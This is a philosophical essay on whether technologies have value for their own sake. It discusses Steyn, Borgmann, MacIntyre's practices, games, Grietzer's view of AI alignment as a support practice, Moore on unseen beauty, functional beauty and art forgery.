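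Steyn draws a parallel with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The belief corresponds to the artefact, the justification to the maker's intention, and the truth to the artefact's working. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that someone can have a justified belief that is true only by luck, which doesn't seem to be knowledge. Steyn constructs similar cases for technology. Bob makes a watch but forgets to put in the mechanism, so the hands stay at seven o'clock. Rachel buys it and happens to look at it only at seven in the morning and seven in the evening. People made the watch, Bob intended it to tell the time, and it gives Rachel the right time whenever she looks, yet it is fit only for scrap.

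Steyn doesn't try to repair the definition. Linda Zagzebski argued that lucky cases will always arise for definitions of knowledge that leave some gap between justification and truth, and Steyn thinks the same is true of intention and function. The problem seems to be that the watch's success isn't due to anything Bob did well. Steyn later argues that technology is valuable because it is to its makers' credit. If that is right, it explains why Bob's watch is worthless even though it meets the definition.

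### Steyn's case for technology as an end

Steyn starts from his own reactions. A former housemate worked on the Mars Rover project, and Steyn came to think that spacecraft were wonderful, though he had no plans to go into space and wasn't thinking of economic benefits. He concedes that nobody can fully justify a final value by argument. He observes that philosophers who defend the value of wilderness mostly describe it well and hope that readers will agree.

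Such reactions are harder to explain by usefulness in Steyn's next example, Rube Goldberg machines, which perform a simple task through a long and absurd chain of steps. People hold competitions to build them. Steyn thinks spectators enjoy more than the spectacle, because they are also thinking about the engineering and how the parts work together. He says something similar about the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which is over 800 metres tall and impresses people who will never visit it. Steyn answers the possible objection that the tower is just a status symbol by asking why a very tall building would bring status if nobody saw anything in it to admire.

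Steyn then asks what in technology has this value. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a true opinion about the road gets a traveller to his destination just as well as knowledge would, so it is hard to see why knowledge is better. Similarly, a tool that works by accident is as useful as a designed one. He therefore argues first that working artefacts are good, and then that those made on purpose have some further value.

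Steyn's argument about working artefacts is based on freedom. Amartya Sen compared a person who starves because he has no food with one who fasts for religious reasons. Both go hungry, but the second is better off because he could have eaten. Philosophers who agree often conclude that having options is good in itself. Artefacts give people options that their bodies don't, such as flying, or looking at a cell. Steyn admits that this makes artefacts a means to freedom, but adds that they are effectively the only means beyond our bare bodies. But oxygen is the only means of staying alive, and that doesn't make it valuable for its own sake. The argument also doesn't cover the Rube Goldberg machine, which gives nobody any options worth having.

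The argument about intention is more promising. Some philosophers hold that knowledge is better than lucky true belief because it is to the knower's credit. Steyn holds that making something that works is similarly to the maker's credit. He thinks this is why people are proud of a meal they cooked or a scarf they knitted even when shops sell better ones. Unlike Gwen Bradford in her account of achievement, he requires no minimum difficulty and says only that credit comes in degrees. Groups can earn credit too. When a parent and child build a soapbox car, Steyn thinks that part of the value is in their having made something together, in addition to the car itself and the pleasant afternoon.

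Steyn claims that in such cases we value the doing as well as the knowing. Two examples support him against the objection that we admire only the knowledge. He asks us to imagine that NASA's staff knew everything they needed to fly a spacecraft and had tested it all in simulations, but never built one. He thinks that would be much less good than what happened. The Burj Khalifa is an even better example, since its engineers didn't need to know much that the builders of shorter towers hadn't known.

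They also suggest that the value is in making or using the thing rather than in the thing itself. Steyn acknowledges this, calling it "a small technical point", and answers that someone who values technology and someone who values its production will both want more technology produced. But they will disagree about what to do once it has been produced. If a fire destroys a museum of early engines, someone who values the engines has lost a great deal, while someone who values only their production has lost nothing of final value, because the feat of building them is as great as it ever was.

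### Beauty and creativity in technology

Steyn adds two arguments based on qualities that technologies share with other things. Nick Zangwill distinguishes verdicts, such as "this is beautiful", from more specific judgements, such as "this is elegant" or "this is dainty", which describe ways of being beautiful or ugly. Saying that a painting shows a flower with delicacy is an aesthetic judgement, while saying only that it shows a flower is not. Steyn applies this to a kitchen cabinet with a soft-closing door. How smoothly the door closes may be beautiful, though the fact that it closes is not. On this account, a machine's function contributes to its beauty but is distinct from it, much as a football pass has to reach a teammate before anyone calls it beautiful.

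Steyn finds exploding rockets a difficult case. They can look magnificent, although on Zangwill's approach their beauty should depend on their success. Steyn leaves this for Zangwill to resolve. He is also unsure how far to take the comparison with art. He calls it "laughable" to suggest that a twist-top bottle has the aesthetic value of an artwork, but wonders whether the difference is only one of degree.

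Steyn uses Berys Gaut's definition of creativity as the capacity to produce original and valuable things "by flair". Flair involves judgement, so painting by numbers doesn't count. A single cola bottle isn't original, because there are billions of them, but the first design was, and perhaps so was the process that made the bottles so cheap. If creativity has final value, requiring a thing to have final value in order to be creative would make the account circular, so Steyn requires only that the thing be useful for something. He accepts that an ingenious method of torture would then have some value as an instance of creativity, though other considerations would far outweigh it.

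If these arguments work, they show that beautiful or inventive technologies have some final value, but not that technology as such does. Sunsets can be beautiful and theories can be creative without being technologies. A standard grey filing cabinet may be neither beautiful nor creative, even though it is an intentional, functional artefact that works reliably.

### Enthusiasm and efficiency

A former head of a publicly funded technology agency complained to Steyn that her robotics team was obsessed with building a humanoid robot, but couldn't say what good it would do anyone and didn't much care. Steyn remarks that "perhaps this is just fine". The team has the enthusiasm for technology that van de Poel counts among the values internal to engineering, but valuing technology for its own sake doesn't make it valuable for its own sake. Tucker objects that people who defend the pen and the dress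 as valuable for their own sake move too easily from what people value to what is valuable, and Steyn's reliance on his own reactions is open to the same objection.

According to Steyn's summary of *The Technological Society*, the French thinker Jacques Ellul argued that modern society had come to value efficiency for its own sake in every area of life, and that this makes people lose sight of freedom, truth, beauty and justice. Steyn presents his own thesis partly as a reply to critics of technology like Ellul.

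The two are closer than that suggests. As Steyn himself notes, Ellul mainly criticised the habit of treating everything as an instrument, rather than the objects themselves. Someone who cares about efficiency above all has no interest in a machine that takes forty steps to crack an egg, and will replace the enamelled pan as soon as something lighter and cheaper comes out. Loving either object for its own sake means resisting the attitude that worried Ellul. His worry applies better to the robotics team. People who want to build a thing whatever it is for may stop asking whether it is ugly or will put somebody under constant surveillance, even if they don't care about efficiency.

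### Taking away usefulness, pleasure and admiration

We can test these intuitions by removing the other things that might explain them. The usefulness of a machine that cracks an egg in forty steps explains very little, since anyone can crack an egg faster by hand. To remove the pleasure of watching it, we can put the machine in a locked barn, where a timer sets it off every morning and nobody will ever see it. Some people may feel that the world is still slightly better for having it. Others will think it only wastes eggs. Korsgaard would now probably agree with the second group. In *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025), part of a book in progress, she argues that everything good must be good for someone, and it is hard to see whom this machine is good for.

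If a flood had happened to sweep a heap of scrap into exactly this arrangement, the machine would still astonish us, but in the way that a rock that looks like a face does. Steyn says his appreciation comes largely from thinking about the craft involved, so he should expect to lose most of it in this case. Admiration for the makers seems to explain more of our attitude to the machine than usefulness or pleasure does.

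The machine could still have been valuable for its own sake even if it would not be without its makers. Nobody who believes in *extrinsic* final value claims that Lincoln's pen would matter without Lincoln. If Tenen is right, admiration for people can give us a reason to value what they made, and that reason disappears when we imagine the object without them. Imagining an object without its relations can therefore only test for value that is intrinsic in the strict sense.

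A fairer test is to replace the object while keeping all its benefits. Suppose a museum could secretly exchange Lincoln's pen for a perfect replica. Visitors would learn from the replica and enjoy it just as much, but most people would object to the exchange. If the pen were only a means to those benefits, they would have no reason to object. Someone might insist that visitors also want contact with the real pen, but it is not obvious how this differs from caring about the pen itself.

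Most technology does badly on this test. If someone replaced your kettle overnight with another of the same model and age, you would have no complaint, unless the old one was a wedding present. The test therefore gives no support to the claim that kettles are good for their own sake, though it gives some support to the claim about the pen. It doesn't prove that the kettle has no final value, because the owner of an enamelled pan might accept an identical pan and still love such pans for more than their usefulness.

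### Whether more gadgets are always better

Steyn says that the value he has in mind would make him want more technology, other things being equal. He takes this from Moore's view of value, on which good states of affairs add up. It seems to follow that a world with ten million plastic banana slicers is better than the same world with nine million, even if no one ever uses the extra million.

Steyn can avoid the worst of this. A slicer that nobody uses may not count as functional. Sen remarked that a second car, identical to the first but with a slightly faulty gearbox, adds little or nothing to its owner's opportunities, and the same is true of a second banana slicer. The creativity is mainly in the first design. Steyn also thinks a world where everyone had the same things would be duller than a varied one, though he treats variety as increasing the value of technology, not as a separate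 good. So his arguments favour more kinds of technology over more copies, except for the argument from credit, since every competently made copy is to somebody's credit, if only a little.

Harmful devices are a harder problem. A well-made thumbscrew is an intentional, functional artefact, and its metalwork probably does its maker credit. Steyn would presumably say, as he does about ingenious torture, that it has some final value but that its harm far outweighs this. Many people would say that the craftsmanship makes the thumbscrew worse. They can still believe that good workmanship has final value in a frying pan if they agree with Korsgaard that such value can depend on conditions, and add that the object must serve a decent purpose. Steyn's way of adding up values makes this position harder to hold.

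People who place final value in particular objects, rather than in the existence of technology, don't have to want more of anything. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth less if many of them survive. They also cite Beardsley's example of a rare stamp, which would lose its value if the Post Office printed a few hundred million more. A factory can't add to this sort of value just by making more pens, though one of its pens may gain it if someone uses it to sign a treaty.

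## The view that the value lies in what people do with technologies

If a factory-made pen can gain final value because someone signs a treaty with it, then perhaps the signing matters and the pen is merely part of it. Some philosophers hold a general version of this view, that final goods belong to activities such as making music, doing mathematics or cooking for friends. On their view, a technology shares in these goods when it is part of the activity, but not when it replaces the activity.

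Suppose a woman wants to hear a Chopin waltz in her living room. She could spend most of the winter learning it on the piano, use a player piano that works the keys for her, or play a recording. The recording would probably sound best, since a concert pianist made it. If she wanted only the sound, learning the piano would be a very poor way to get it. Yet plenty of people practise pieces they already own on record, and they don't seem to be making a mistake about means and ends.

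### Goods internal to a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who plays only because he pays her in candy. As long as she wants only the candy, she has good reason to cheat whenever she can get away with it. If she comes to care about playing well, cheating no longer makes sense, because she would be defeating only herself.

The candy is an *external good*, like the money and prestige that adult players win, and there are always other ways to get such things. The goods *internal* to chess are available only to people who play chess or something very like it. *Missing the point?* (2026), an essay on MacIntyre's distinction, gives tactical awareness and a particular kind of strategic imagination as examples. MacIntyre uses the word *practice* for a complex, cooperative activity that has internal goods and its own standards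 of excellence.

For the pianist, applause is an external good. An internal good might be the ability to keep a steady beat in the left hand while the right hand lingers over a phrase. She can admire this skill on the recording, but she can't acquire it just by listening.

Internal goods can include the things a practice produces, not only skills or experiences. *Missing the point?* explains that MacIntyre counts both excellent portraits and the life of a painter among the internal goods of portrait painting. So someone can hold that final goods belong to practices and still care a great deal about what those practices produce.

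### Borgmann on things and devices

The philosopher Albert Borgmann applied a similar contrast to household technology. His 1984 chapter *The Difference Between Things and Devices* describes how people in Montana kept warm a hundred years earlier. Someone had to fell trees, split logs and build a fire each morning. The stove gave everyone in the family a job and a place to gather. Borgmann calls the stove a *thing*, meaning that using it requires skill and involvement in its surroundings.

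Central heating supplies only the warmth. Borgmann calls it a *device*. The *commodity* is what a device is for, and the *machinery* is whatever delivers it. Engineers can change the machinery completely without bothering anyone, as when a quartz watch replaces a spring-driven one. Over time the machinery tends to shrink or disappear from view, while the commodity becomes quicker, safer and easier to get. Borgmann says a stereo "furnishes music" in this way.

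The Patheos blog post *The Digital Device Paradigm* puts the piano and the player piano on opposite sides of Borgmann's line. It quotes the novelist William Gaddis, who planned a history of the player piano and thought the machine offered "the pleasure of creating without work, practice, or the taking of time". But the line isn't perfectly sharp. Many player pianos have levers for speed and loudness, so the operator can shape the music a little. Gaddis reported on a five-year-old in Seattle who was an expert at demonstrating them, which took skill, though much less than playing the piano.

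Verbeek (2002), in *Devices of Engagement*, objects that Borgmann uses "engagement" to mean both exertion and meaningful activity. People chopped wood because they were cold, and a thermostat spares them the chopping without obviously depriving them of anything meaningful. But people play the piano or go running for its own sake, and no device can do this for them more efficiently. Verbeek concludes that devices threaten such activities only indirectly, by encouraging a habit of consumption that takes up the time for them.

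This view seems right about the woman who already loves playing, since she can still play, though she may perhaps spend some evenings listening to the recording instead. It may underestimate the effect on people who haven't started. Before there were recordings, a family that wanted music at home needed somebody to play it, and some of the children who learned for that reason must have come to love playing. The family's need gave them a reason to start, as the candy does in MacIntyre's example. A cheap device that plays recordings removes that need, and so removes one of the ways people discover the internal goods of playing.

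### Whether this is only a point about good use

Someone who agrees with Pitt might object that Borgmann has only described good and bad uses of technologies. In *On Instruments and Aesthetics*, Steven A. Miller defends a version of this objection drawn from the philosopher Larry Hickman. On this view, tools have no fixed essence that determines how people deal with them. A microwave can heat a packaged dinner, but it can also help a serious cook who has no room for an oven. Miller adds that the home cooking Borgmann's followers admire often depended on women's unpaid work and restricted their lives.

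The recording illustrates the objection that value lies in what people do with technologies. If the pianist replays one bar forty times to hear how the performer delays the third beat, the recording becomes part of her practising. For someone who has compared twenty performances of the waltz, listening may be a practice with its own internal goods. The piano, on the other hand, may go unplayed for twenty years and be used only as a stand for family photographs.

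The Frailest Thing's *Technology and the Inadequacy of Values Talk* (2019) replies on Borgmann's behalf that the means matter because a device changes the end it delivers. Warmth from a radiator, for example, is not quite the same good that a family had around the stove. The reply is fair, but a critic can still say that what the family does in the evening matters more than how it heats the room.

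A stronger reply, which fits Klenk's account of affordances, is that a piano and a stereo allow different actions. A piano's sound depends on how the player strikes each key, so there are many ways to play the waltz badly and a few ways to play it well. Someone who presses the start button on a stereo can't play the waltz badly, and so can't play it well either. The objection is therefore correct that the final value is in the playing and not in the piano. But the piano's design makes that playing possible, which is true of the piano even when nobody is using it.

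### Games as the clearest case

Games are probably the clearest case of value in the doing, because what the players are trying to bring about is usually worthless in itself. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, a two-part paper, discuss this definition, and Thomas Hurka's part sets out its three elements:

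1. The players have a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that a ball should enter a hole in the ground.
2. The rules forbid the most efficient means to this goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand.
3. The players willingly accept these rules because the rules make the game possible.

The third element excludes a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He uses inefficient means, but he would gladly give them up.

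Hurka argues that it doesn't matter whether a ball is in a hole, so any value golf has apart from the fun must come from the process of getting it there. He finds two sources of value in that process. The first is difficulty, which he thinks is good in itself. He thinks building up a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace normally isn't, mainly because building a business is harder. The second is the attitude of players who accept the rules because they make the game hard. Hurka argues that if difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is a further good. A professional who cares only about the prize money plays golf but lacks this second good.

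Hurka offers a simple model of why complex activities are worth more. Each goal a person achieves, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for each goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose that to play the waltz the woman must master the left-hand part and the right-hand part, and that each of these requires her to master two smaller things, such as the leaps in the bass and the chords that follow them. The four smallest goals are worth one unit each, the two parts three each, and the waltz seven, for a total of seventeen. Seven unrelated goals would be worth only seven units, and starting the stereo is worth one. The numbers are artificial, as Hurka says of his parallel model for knowledge, but they show how value could depend on the structure of an activity and not on the importance of its goal.

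In Hurka's model, reaching the goal still matters, so a player who does everything right but loses through bad luck has done something less valuable than one who wins. John Tasioulas, replying to Hurka, argues that the primary good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* argues that neither is exactly right. The dispute affects which games are worth playing, since an easy game can be good play, but both Hurka and Tasioulas locate the good in what the players do.

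The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts that difficulty can have value but emphasises that people can find their own actions beautiful. A chess player may enjoy the elegance of her escape from a trap as she works it out. He thinks game designers make this possible by working in the medium of agency. A designer specifies what the players will want, what they can do and what will get in their way. In *Sign*, one of his examples, the players take the parts of deaf children who have no common language and have to invent one without speaking. For two hours they care intensely about conveying a single thought with their hands.

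On Nguyen's account, a game is a technology built so that people can act well, or at least in interesting ways. This makes it harder to attribute the value only to good use, because the designer chose the goals and obstacles to produce that kind of action. The power to set goals can also be harmful outside games, where scores and rankings can come to determine what people want. Nguyen calls this value capture.

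A piano isn't a game, and its makers don't add obstacles on purpose. But now that recordings exist, playing a Chopin waltz has begun to look like a game, because the pianist uses ten fingers to get a sound she could get by pressing a button. Suits would probably welcome the comparison. He imagined a utopia in which people could order houses by telepathy, and one inhabitant chooses to build them by carpentry because that takes more skill. Most pianists would resist the comparison, though. The waltz isn't trivial in the way that getting a ball into a hole is, and they want to play it themselves, which no button can do for them.

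### Promoting mathematics by doing mathematics

Where the goal of an activity does matter, the value of the process is harder to separate from the value of the result. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), an essay on AI alignment, argues that we shouldn't expect to separate them in the best human practices. Grietzer takes the idea of a practice from MacIntyre and sums up its logic as "promote x x-ingly". A good mathematician promotes excellent mathematics by doing excellent mathematics. She doesn't bribe referees, even if she is sure that her theory deserves to win. Grietzer argues that if every scientist used fraud and threats to spread what he believed was true, scientists could no longer work together to find the truth.

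Grietzer's main evidence is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao observes that mathematics can be good in many ways, such as having an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear explanation, and that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in others. The very best pieces belong to a larger story that later mathematicians continue. On Grietzer's reading, a piece of mathematics is excellent partly *because* it builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more.

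This makes it difficult to say whether a fine theorem is a means or an end. Grietzer thinks that when something people valued for its own sake turns out to be useful, many philosophers explain its intrinsic value away and conclude that its value was instrumental all along. Grietzer draws the opposite conclusion. People who defend research in quantum physics often mention the technology it made possible. They mean that the research belongs to a larger whole whose parts help one another to flourish, not that the technology is all the research is good for. Grietzer compares an action in such a practice to a note in a melody. Each note leads to the next, but it would be odd to call it a means of reaching the last bar.

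The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that the distinction between instrumental and final value fails. Korsgaard's distinctions already allow one thing to have both kinds of value, and Grietzer gives an example of something that has one kind without the other. A billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would help mathematics enormously without being good mathematics, and we can easily say that its value is instrumental. Grietzer treats this as an exception to what ordinarily happens, but it still suggests that the two values are distinct, even if they are usually found together in a practice.

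Practices also need outside help, such as building offices for mathematicians or tuning a pianist's piano. Grietzer calls such work a *support practice* and gives the example of a couples' therapist, whose work is bound up with the couple's relationship but clearly distinct from it. Similarly, a piano tuner makes a waltz sound better without playing any of it. Grietzer proposes that the theory of AI alignment should mainly be a theory of how to give this kind of support. This idea usefully explains how a technology can serve a practice without replacing it, but it doesn't settle which tasks count as support. For example, a pianist may be glad to have a machine turn her pages but not choose her fingering.

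### Beauty that people make together

Some of these goods belong to activities that people share. In *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, Cross (2024) describes Sacred Harp singing, an American tradition named after an 1844 hymnal. The singers sit in a hollow square, with one of the four voice parts on each side, and take turns leading from the middle, without an audience. Cross argues that they value making something together that none of them could make alone, and that an aesthetic life without any such goods would be like a life without friendship.

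A critic might say that beautiful music and good company are two separate goods, and that people who can't sing at all would have just as much fun making a noise together. Cross answers by comparing singing together to friendship, saying that we could get pleasure, trust and intimacy separately, but we care about how friendship combines them. He also argues that people who sing only for their own pleasure are cut off from this good, since they treat the other singers as sources of pleasure rather than as partners. He grants that some pleasures are essentially social, but thinks the singers value the joint work itself and not only the pleasure it gives.

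The hymnal is itself a technology. It prints the notes in different shapes for "fa", "so" and "la", a system that teachers developed for vocal training in the 1800s. The shapes help people take part, whereas a recording of the same hymn lets a listener hear the harmony without singing. But Cross extends social aesthetic goods beyond performers to audiences whose enthusiasm drives a band to play better, and to people who go to the cinema to share a film. So four friends who put on the recording of the waltz and argue about whether it is too fast may also be sharing in such a good.

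### Cures, theorems and other products

A more serious objection is that the approach undervalues products. A patient with an infection wants to get better, and it matters little to her whether the drug came from twenty years of brilliant research or from a lucky accident. Similarly, a theorem is true no matter how someone proved it.

*Challenging Utopia* (Sharpe, 2023), an undergraduate thesis on AI, distinguishes two kinds of value a task can have. A task has *product value* if its outcome is valuable to someone, and *process value* if the person doing it finds value in doing it, whatever the outcome. Building a sandcastle can have process value alone, since the tide will wash the castle away. Doing the laundry usually has only product value, and cooking can have both. For Sharpe, process value depends on what the individual gets out of the task. Hurka makes the stronger claim that excellence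 in a difficult activity is good apart from any pleasure it gives.

The philosophers who defend the value of doing mostly accept that products matter. Borgmann, in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, grants that technology has served us well against hunger and disease. He objects to what happens when people turn to it for richer experiences. Hurka goes further and says that a good result makes the activity itself better. He thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because Mandela's equally difficult work freed a nation. In an example Hurka borrows from Derek Parfit, a person spends his life trying to save Venice. Hurka holds that if the city survives because of his efforts, even after his death, his life's work was better in itself than if the city had sunk.

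This has an awkward consequence, which Hurka accepts. If people could cure every disease by pushing a button, they could still perform today's complicated medical procedures as a sort of game. But their activity would lack a final value that doctors' work has now, because nobody's recovery would depend on it. Yet it would be monstrous to keep the diseases so that doctors had worthwhile work. The button is clearly better on balance, because the patients' recovery is worth far more than the value lost from the doctors' work.

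The theorem is harder to judge, because it resembles MacIntyre's portraits. Mathematicians want the result, but they also want to find the proof and understand why it works. If a machine proves the theorem, the result is just as useful to an engineer as if a person had proved it. The mathematicians who hoped to prove it first have lost that chance, though they may still learn a great deal from working through the proof. Whether the proof counts as anybody's achievement is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as the "achievement gap".

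## Whether beauty needs a maker or a beholder

It is not clear that a beautiful thing is worth anything if nobody ever sees it, and people also disagree about whether it matters who made it. These questions are separate, because people can see a waterfall that nobody made, and a potter can make a vase that shatters in the kiln before anyone sees it.

### Moore's two worlds

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "no one would consider it rational to aim at the production of beauty" in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He allowed that an artist may work without thinking of the people who will look at the result. But he thought that people who call beauty objective mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty would exist without any minds. He concluded that it is reasonable to pursue beauty and knowledge only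 so far as they make human lives happier or more excellent.

G. E. Moore quotes this passage in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies that he does consider it rational. He asks us to imagine one world with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in the most exquisite proportions, and another that is "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful one to exist. He adds that if nothing better could come of our efforts, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

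Moore calls the example extreme, admits that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would matter more, and agrees that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it. But he needs only one exception to refute Sidgwick's claim that nothing outside human existence is good as an end.

He may not have found one. To compare the two worlds we have to picture them, and picturing a sunset is a little like looking at one, so the reader becomes something like a viewer even though Moore's worlds contain none. Moore also fills the ugly world with whatever is "most disgusting to us", which brings back the human reactions that the example was supposed to leave out. His defenders can reply that we often think about times when we won't exist, such as the years after our deaths, without imagining ourselves as witnesses. That seems right, so the objection doesn't refute Moore.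 But it does offer a second explanation of why the beautiful world seems better, and we can't use the thought experiment to decide which explanation is correct.

This limit applies to the isolation test in general. If we still prefer a thing when it can have no effects on anyone, the test shows that we don't prefer it for its effects, but it can't show whether the preference is right. Moore accepts this in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, where he says that once we have put the question clearly, only our reflective judgement can decide it.

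### Moore's retreat

Moore's chapter *The Ideal* already gives unseen beauty much less value than the two worlds suggest. Moore says that the mere existence of a beautiful thing has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of it. He also says the beautiful should probably be defined as "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". A sunset on an empty planet can meet this definition, because admiring it would be good if anyone were there, but meeting the definition doesn't make the sunset itself good.

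By 1912 Moore seemed to have given up even that small remainder. He wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing could be intrinsically bad without some feeling in it. It follows that the heap of filth is not bad in itself and the beautiful world is not good in itself, so neither is better than the other. Moore gives no argument for this view and puts it forward, with some hesitation, on the last pages of a short book. He no longer trusted his own example, which is the best known, and that is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that his first judgement was mistaken.

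### Whether all final value needs a conscious subject

The claim that final value always needs a conscious subject comes in stricter and looser versions. Moore held in 1912 that anything good must include consciousness as a part. Korsgaard holds in her recent work that a good thing has to be good for someone. Sidgwick speaks only of *possible* contemplation, which is the easiest condition to meet. Painted jars in a sealed tomb can meet it, because an archaeologist may open the tomb one day. On Moore's later view, the jars are not part of anything good until she opens it.

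All three versions appeal mainly because, without conscious beings, nothing can matter to anyone. If the beautiful world turned into the ugly one, nobody would lose anything. An opponent can answer that this argument assumes what it was supposed to prove, that every loss must be somebody's loss.

The best-known case on the opponent's side comes from the philosopher Richard Routley, who in 1973 described the last man on earth destroying every living thing he can reach before he dies. Most people think he does wrong, though no one will be left to care. We can adapt the case to beauty by supposing that he smashes the art in a museum instead. Many would still condemn him, but perhaps for his contempt rather than for the loss of the art. If he dies peacefully and an earthquake destroys the art a week later, it is much harder to say that anything bad has happened.

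A machine can make the case cleaner because nobody in it behaves well or badly. Suppose a solar-powered glassworks in a desert melts sand and blows bowls to designs that never repeat, any of which would delight a visitor. After the last person dies, the machine keeps making bowls that no one will ever see. Sidgwick would call its work pointless, and it seems Moore would have agreed in 1912, although in 1903 he would have counted each bowl as a very small good.

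To apply the isolation test, we can compare this machine with a twin that melts the same sand into grey lumps. Most people would probably choose the bowls if they had to. But if each new bowl made the world a little better, a glassworks that ran ten times as fast would be clearly preferable, and I doubt that many readers prefer it. This suggests that we chose the bowls because we liked the image of them shining in the sand, which more bowls don't improve, and not because each bowl adds value.

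Moore could reply that the value of a collection need not be the sum of the values of the things in it. He would need a reply like this anyway, because otherwise a negligible good, repeated for long enough, would outweigh everything people have ever enjoyed. But if more bowls don't add value, it is hard to say what the machine achieves by continuing to run. A technology could probably keep producing beauty after the last person died, but it seems unlikely that what it produced would have final value. Someone who finds the silent glassworks wonderful can disagree without contradicting herself.

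### A beautiful thing and someone who appreciates it

Before his retreat, Moore had already described a middle position that does not depend on the two worlds. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he argues that a whole can be worth far more, or far less, than its parts would be worth separately. He later calls such wholes organic unities. His example is consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is conscious of it, and consciousness has little value on its own, since we are often conscious of dull things, but the two together are very valuable. In made-up numbers, a glass bowl and consciousness might each be worth one unit, while looking at the bowl with delight is worth fifty.

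Moore holds that appreciating something beautiful requires perceiving the qualities that make it beautiful and feeling an emotion that suits them. He asks what the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth to someone who was conscious of none of its notes. He also describes someone who hears every note but none of the relations between them, and so misses even the smallest beautiful elements in the piece. Each has part of an ordinary concertgoer's experience but lacks what makes it valuable.

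On Moore's account, a beautiful bridge is more than a means to pleasant feelings. A pill that caused the same feelings would leave out part of what is good, because the sweep of the cables is part of what the viewer appreciates. The bridge therefore belongs to a whole that has final value and includes someone's appreciation of it, even if the bridge has hardly any final value on its own. This gives engineers a reason to make a bridge beautiful where people will see it, but no reason to build the glassworks for an empty planet.

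Moore adds true belief to the list. He imagines a person who spends eternity enjoying lovely scenery and the company of admirable people, wrongly believing that they exist. He judges this much worse than a universe in which the scenery and the people are real, and he thinks the false belief itself is part of the reason. This problem doesn't arise for someone who enjoys a painting of an imaginary valley without believing that the valley exists.

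These examples concern whether the beautiful thing exists and leave aside where it came from. But Moore also says that knowing what makes up a beautiful object seems able to add greatly to the value of contemplating it. If knowing its origin can do the same, then what the beholder believes about the maker may matter even if all beauty needs a beholder. A woman who loves a portrait because she thinks a painter laboured over it, when a program made it in seconds, would then have something less good than she supposes. Her neighbour, who likes the colours and has never wondered about the artist, would lose nothing.

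### Beauty in things that work

For engineered objects, knowing what a thing is for seems to matter more than knowing who designed it. Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson develop this idea in *Functional Beauty* (2008), where they argue that knowing an object's function can affect how it looks. A car may look powerful, for example, and a plain tool may look elegant because nothing in it seems superfluous. A feature that looks wrong for that kind of object but still works can also create a pleasing tension, such as a bridge deck so thin that we half expect it to sag.

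An old difficulty for views like this is that an object can have many uses. A church can serve as a concert hall or a barn, and it might look right for one use and wrong for another. Parsons and Carlson answer with an idea from the philosophy of biology. We have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so that is what hearts are for. Similarly, shops still sell corkscrews because earlier ones pulled corks and people wanted that. An artefact's proper function depends on this history of success, not on how somebody happens to use it or what one designer intended.

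If they are right, functional beauty doesn't need a human designer. An engineer may ask a program for the lightest bracket that will carry a certain load, and the result often looks more like bone than metalwork. If it looks fit for its load, it can be beautiful in the same way as a heron's leg. The coal viaduct can too, though its builder cared only about the cost of timber. The account is somewhat harder to apply to the first object of a wholly new kind, which has no predecessors to give it a function. Functional beauty also still needs a fairly well-informed beholder, since someone who takes the bracket for a small sculpture will miss its fitness for the load.

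### Forgery and performance

People care much more about the maker when the object is a painting. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius announced the discovery of a masterpiece by Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, under arrest for selling another supposed Vermeer to Hermann Göring, confessed that he had painted both. The confession didn't change how the canvas in Rotterdam looked, but few critics have called it a masterpiece since.

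Formalists hold that only the look of a picture or the sound of a piece of music counts towards its aesthetic value, so they think those critics changed their minds for a bad reason. The critic Clive Bell wrote in 1914 that we need nothing from life, including knowledge of its ideas and affairs, to appreciate a work of art. In 1965 Alfred Lessing argued similarly that if Van Meegeren's painting was beautiful when people believed it was a Vermeer, it is just as beautiful now. He thought it lacked originality, because painting in 1937 as Vermeer had painted in the seventeenth century was no great discovery.

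Denis Dutton replied to this way of thinking in a 1979 article on forgery, *Artistic Crimes*. He argued that every work of art is also a performance, in that it shows how somebody solved certain problems with the materials available. We can't fully say what a work is until we know what the artist had to overcome, and a forgery misleads us about that. In one of his examples, a listener raves about a pianist's speed and control in a recording of Liszt, then learns from a friend that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. He loses his enthusiasm, although the recording still sounds the same.

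The formalist can say that the listener has lost only a belief about the pianist, and that if the recording sounded wonderful a minute ago, it still does. This is true of some of what he admired, such as the brightness of the sound, which is the same whoever or whatever produced it. But he was wrong to admire the pianist's control over those runs, because there was none. Gwen Bradford, who makes difficulty part of achievement, would presumably agree that there was less to admire.

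Dutton's argument is strongest where these two kinds of praise are hard to separate. Calling a passage "daring" or "effortless" describes how it sounds, but the words make little sense unless someone might have failed or struggled. "Symmetrical" and "blue" don't depend on a maker in this way, so a picture from an image generator can be as blue and symmetrical as any other, and perhaps as beautiful in its composition. But "daring" may be true of it only if a person took the risk.

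### Judging work without knowing who made it

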